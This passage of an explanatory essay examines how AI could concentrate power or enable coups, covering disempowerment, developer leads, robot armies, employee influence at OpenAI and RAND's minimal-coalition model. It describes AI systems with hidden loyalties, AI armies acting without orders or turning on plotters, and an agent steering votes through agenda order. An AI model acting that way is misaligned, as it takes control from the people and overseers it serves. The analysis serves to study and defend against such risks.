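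Citizens might not notice their loss of influence at first, because public services could improve and crime could fall. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people lose influence but stay comfortable, and absolute disempowerment when they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

Oil is an imperfect precedent for a state that doesn't need its citizens' labor. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that already work may survive a change in where the state gets its money. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and its army.

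*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects to this kind of reasoning more generally. A concentration of power doesn't by itself show that people will lose power permanently, so anyone who predicts a permanent loss must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. Kulveit and colleagues' explanation is that companies can spend the profits from replacing workers on influencing laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers. This loop is plausible, but they don't measure its strength, and voters who lose their jobs would have a powerful reason to break it while their votes still counted.

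*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. Progress during 2026 gives this objection little support, though economies can be slow to adopt even very capable technology.

AI could also strengthen institutions. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) mentions better records, better coordination and less corruption as possible benefits, and suggests that the outcome depends on whether AI mainly assists human oversight or replaces it. For example, tax officials who use agents to find errors but still decide each case can refuse to harass the president's opponents. They lose that ability if the agents decide the cases too. Officials who can refuse help keep a country in the "narrow corridor" that Bullock and colleagues describe.

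### Rival developers

Forethought accepts that a coup is much more likely if one AI project is far ahead of the others. It expected the number of leading projects to shrink because training was becoming more expensive, whoever automated AI research first would then make faster progress, and governments might merge projects for security.

The evidence since then is mixed. Kaplan's figures suggest that the size of a single training run matters less than many people thought, and an open-weight Chinese model matched Mythos Preview at building attacks after about five months. But developers use their best models internally before they release them, and five months is much longer than a coup takes. If AI made research ten times faster for the leader alone, a leader five months ahead would make 50 months of progress at today's speed while rivals caught up to its earlier position. 80,000 Hours, a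 career advice organisation, says in its guide *Extreme power concentration* that this speed-up may turn out to be weak, in which case no developer would keep a large lead for long.

Rival AI companies offer less protection against a government that can give orders to all of them. A president who wanted exclusive access to their models could try to use powers like those the US government used to restrict Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. However, the companies would know what the president had asked for and could challenge it in court.

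### Physical limits

Building an army takes time, factories, metals, batteries and chips. Forethought agrees that today this is too slow and visible for a private group to do in secret. It expects that robots could eventually do the work, and mentions a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might one day cost less than $1. Running 10,000 robots around the clock would then cost at most $240,000 a day instead of $4.3 million. A large AI company could afford even the higher figure. It would be harder to build 10,000 robots without anyone asking what they were for, though a company that already made warehouse robots would have an excuse.

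These physical limits matter less to someone who can hack or command robots that an army already owns. They hardly matter in an executive coup, because a president who replaces uncooperative officials with software needs only computing power. The limits therefore protect most against a company that wants to build a private army and least against a head of state.

Reliance on imported chips makes power harder to hold than to seize. A new ruler could use the chips already in the country for several years, but replacements would mostly have to come from Taiwan. The ruler would need less cooperation from the country's own workers, but would still need foreigners to supply chips.

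Unreliable AI is another obstacle. After the Hugging Face breach, a plotter might hesitate to rely on an AI army that could act without orders. 80,000 Hours expects this fear to discourage some people. But Forethought warns that a plotter may not know the systems are unreliable, and that a coup could succeed for a while before the systems turned on the person who ordered it.

### When safeguards concentrate power

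Any safeguard against one group gives someone else the means to stop that group, and those means could be misused. 80,000 Hours gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which would make it harder for an executive to seize power but might make it easier for officials. Similarly, a single national AI project could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety and make models harder to steal, but it would also remove the rivals who might notice something like Reeves's hidden loyalties.

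Training AI to obey the law raises the question of who decides what the law means. Forethought considers three answers and finds problems with each.

1. The AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules. The authors could then have intentions that nobody else can read in the text.
2. The AI defers to a committee, much as officials defer to a court. If every robot and government agent obeyed the committee completely, the committee could stage a coup. Courts can't do this today because soldiers would ignore a supreme court that awarded itself the powers of a president.
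3. The AI makes its own judgement about what is reasonable. Someone might then find a loophole that it accepted.

Forethought most confidently recommends testing both the rules and the AI on an enormous number of difficult cases, including absurd ones. Testing makes surprises less likely but doesn't settle who should have the final word. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a government may strongly dislike a supplier's answer to that question.

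Forethought also suggests that autonomous weapons should have a remote off-switch. A plotter who controlled the switch could turn off every unit that might resist and leave the loyal ones running. The three-of-five rule would also help here, unless the plotter had chosen the five. 80,000 Hours recommends focusing on measures that are hard to misuse, such as audits for hidden loyalties and more openness about what AI systems can do.

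### What the employees' letter showed

For now AI companies need thousands of skilled people, who could in principle refuse to build something dangerous. In July 2026 employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. An early version had 1,171 names. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that Jasmine Wang, who worked at OpenAI, later counted 1,386 and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of staff at frontier companies. Her guess implies that these companies have roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees.

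The letter is weak evidence of employees' power over their employers, because the employers largely agreed with it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and that OpenAI endorsed the letter's aims as a company. The signers also did not ask any company to slow down, nor did they threaten to stop work. Some of them doubted that pacing was a good idea. Danny Sawyer of Google thought it might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis.

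The letter asks for help with a collective action problem among the companies. Each is under pressure not to slow down alone, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to pause its own model training, so a company can stop briefly by itself after a serious enough incident. A longer pause would give its rivals time to overtake it.

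Employees had much more influence in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, and many threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days. The threat was credible because almost everybody made it at once and had somewhere else to work. But it restored a chief executive whom the board had tried to restrain, so employees can protect a leader's power as well as check it. Several prominent safety researchers had not signed, and some left or lost their jobs over the following months.

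### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI had also brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the breach, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at the company.

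OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired. OpenAI says they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what they had described in public. In its full statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Korbak says a manager told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he was fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni denies leaking any intellectual property.

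Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence, perhaps for legal reasons, and the researchers may not know everything the company found. A company must be able to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, especially when a stolen model could be dangerous, but it could also use a rule against mishandling secrets as a pretext to dismiss someone for another reason.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows that a company can need its staff as a group and still do without any three of them. The researchers wrote that the company's communications had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If that is true, the fear can deter employees from objecting whatever OpenAI's motive was, because they respond to what they believe will happen to them. Refusing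 to work on a dangerous project is therefore also a collective action problem, because someone who objects risks their own job, while everybody shares the benefit if the objection succeeds.

The three kept some influence after losing their jobs. They published a letter that asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models and let staff talk openly with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed. Agreeing in general terms is easy, so a better test is whether the assessors get the access they need and whether employees who work closely with them keep their jobs.

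### How automation changes employees' influence

Automation may not reduce employees' influence steadily. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, and AI agents then let 50 people do the same work. Each of the 50 is responsible for 20 times as much of it, so losing one disrupts the work more. But an executive who wants to do something illegal has to win over only 50 people instead of 1,000, and can choose whom to keep. If each person independently has a 1% chance of warning the authorities, the chance that nobody does rises from 0.004% to about 61%. Once the agents can do the work without any researchers, no researchers remain who could resign or warn the authorities.

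Forethought recommends that employees keep some influence even after AI could replace them. Withholding their labour would no longer give them leverage, so their influence would have to come from rules, such as requiring several people to approve changes to a powerful model, and from legal protection for whistleblowers. Such rules would be easier to win while companies still need their employees.

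### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, an American research organisation, propose a way to measure how few people can control a decision. Their model uses three measures and is based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of people or AI systems that can settle a decision if they agree. It is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves.

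1. How decisive coalitions are distributed.
2. How many members a minimal coalition has.
3. Who belongs to the minimal coalitions, and in particular how many are people and how many are AI systems.

Suppose a tenants' association has a board of five that decides by majority. Any three members can settle a question, so the board has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose three people from five. Each member belongs to six of them. Now suppose some members are too busy to attend and let agents vote for them, and these agents follow the instructions of one colleague, Maya.

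| Votes that Maya's agents cast | Minimal coalitions of people | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Any three members |
| One colleague's | 4 | Maya and any one of the three others who still vote, or those three together |
| Two colleagues' | 1 | Maya alone |

Maya has two colleagues' votes as well as her own, which gives her three of the five, so she no longer needs anybody's agreement. No law has changed, and a majority still decides. The other two members can still attend, speak and vote, and the minutes will still record a vote of five.

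In the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Maya has reached that state on this board. Moon and Boudreaux mainly worry about AI systems taking decisions away from people, but counting minimal coalitions also works when one person uses AI to take decisions away from others.

### Three ways to lose a say

The model has three mechanisms by which AI can reduce people's control over decisions, and the five-member board can illustrate all of them.

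The number of people with a say in a decision can shrink, which Moon and Boudreaux call disenfranchisement. If two members of a five-member board leave and the board gives their work to agents instead of filling their seats, three members remain and any two can decide. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three.

AI systems can also join the group. If the five-member board gives votes to two AI systems, a majority is four out of seven. There are now 35 minimal coalitions, more than before, but only five consist entirely of people. If both systems run on the same model and always vote alike, two members can outvote the other three with the systems' support. The total number of coalitions is therefore misleading without a measure of who belongs to them.

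Finally, AI can control which options people see. Suppose the board has money for one repair and its members rank the options like this.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Roof | Boiler | Lift |
| Two | Boiler | Lift | Roof |
| One | Lift | Roof | Boiler |

In a vote between two options, the roof beats the boiler by 3 to 2, the boiler beats the lift by 4 to 1, and the lift beats the roof by 3 to 2, so no option beats both of the others. An AI agent that schedules the votes can decide which two options meet first, with the winner then facing the third. If the boiler meets the lift first, the roof wins the final vote. If the roof meets the boiler first, the lift wins, and if the lift meets the roof first, the boiler wins. The agent can therefore choose any of the three results without casting a vote, even though every member votes honestly.

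An agent that leaves an option out has even more control, because people may never learn that the option existed. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls control of the agenda the most subtle of the three mechanisms. Software already did this on a small scale at Edge Esmeralda by choosing which possible connections residents saw. Most such filtering is helpful, but it becomes a source of power when the person who sets the filter cares about the result.

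Moon and Boudreaux recommend setting a minimum number of people for coalitions that can make important decisions, such as military ones, and regularly checking how these coalitions change. Boudreaux would also track how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how long they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

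The rate at which people override AI recommendations needs careful interpretation, because people may accept a recommendation out of habit or because it is good. An auditor could tell the difference by occasionally inserting a plainly wrong recommendation where it can do no harm and seeing whether anyone objects.

### What the model leaves out

The end state that Moon and Boudreaux describe also includes unanimity rule, which most people would consider safe. If the tenants' board required unanimity, its only minimal coalition would be all five members, and that coalition would be decisive for every choice. The number of minimal coalitions would fall from ten to one, as it did when Maya took control, but each member would gain a veto. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor must also look at the coalition's size, and should count how many people it takes to block a decision as well as to make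 one.

A count of coalitions also doesn't show how much a decision matters, or whether anyone will carry it out. The board could vote unanimously for a new boiler, and the landlord could still refuse to let the engineers in. The soldiers in Ghana controlled the government and still had to give it up. A count doesn't show whether people who could form a coalition will do so, either. The two members who can still vote against Maya might persuade their absent colleagues to come back, but that takes effort, and each may leave it to the other.

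Anyone using the model needs to know who controls each AI system with a vote. Two AI members might act independently, they might obey the treasurer, or the company that supplies them might be able to change how they vote, and the model should treat each case differently. An auditor who misses a hidden loyalty will put the system in the wrong coalition and conclude that power is more widely spread than it is.

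A single measurement also can't show whether people could regain control, so Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing that separately. Maya's absent colleagues could take back their votes at the next meeting. But a government that had replaced its tax inspectors with an AI system ten years earlier would first have to find people who still knew how to do the job, and meanwhile it would need that system to collect the money to pay them.
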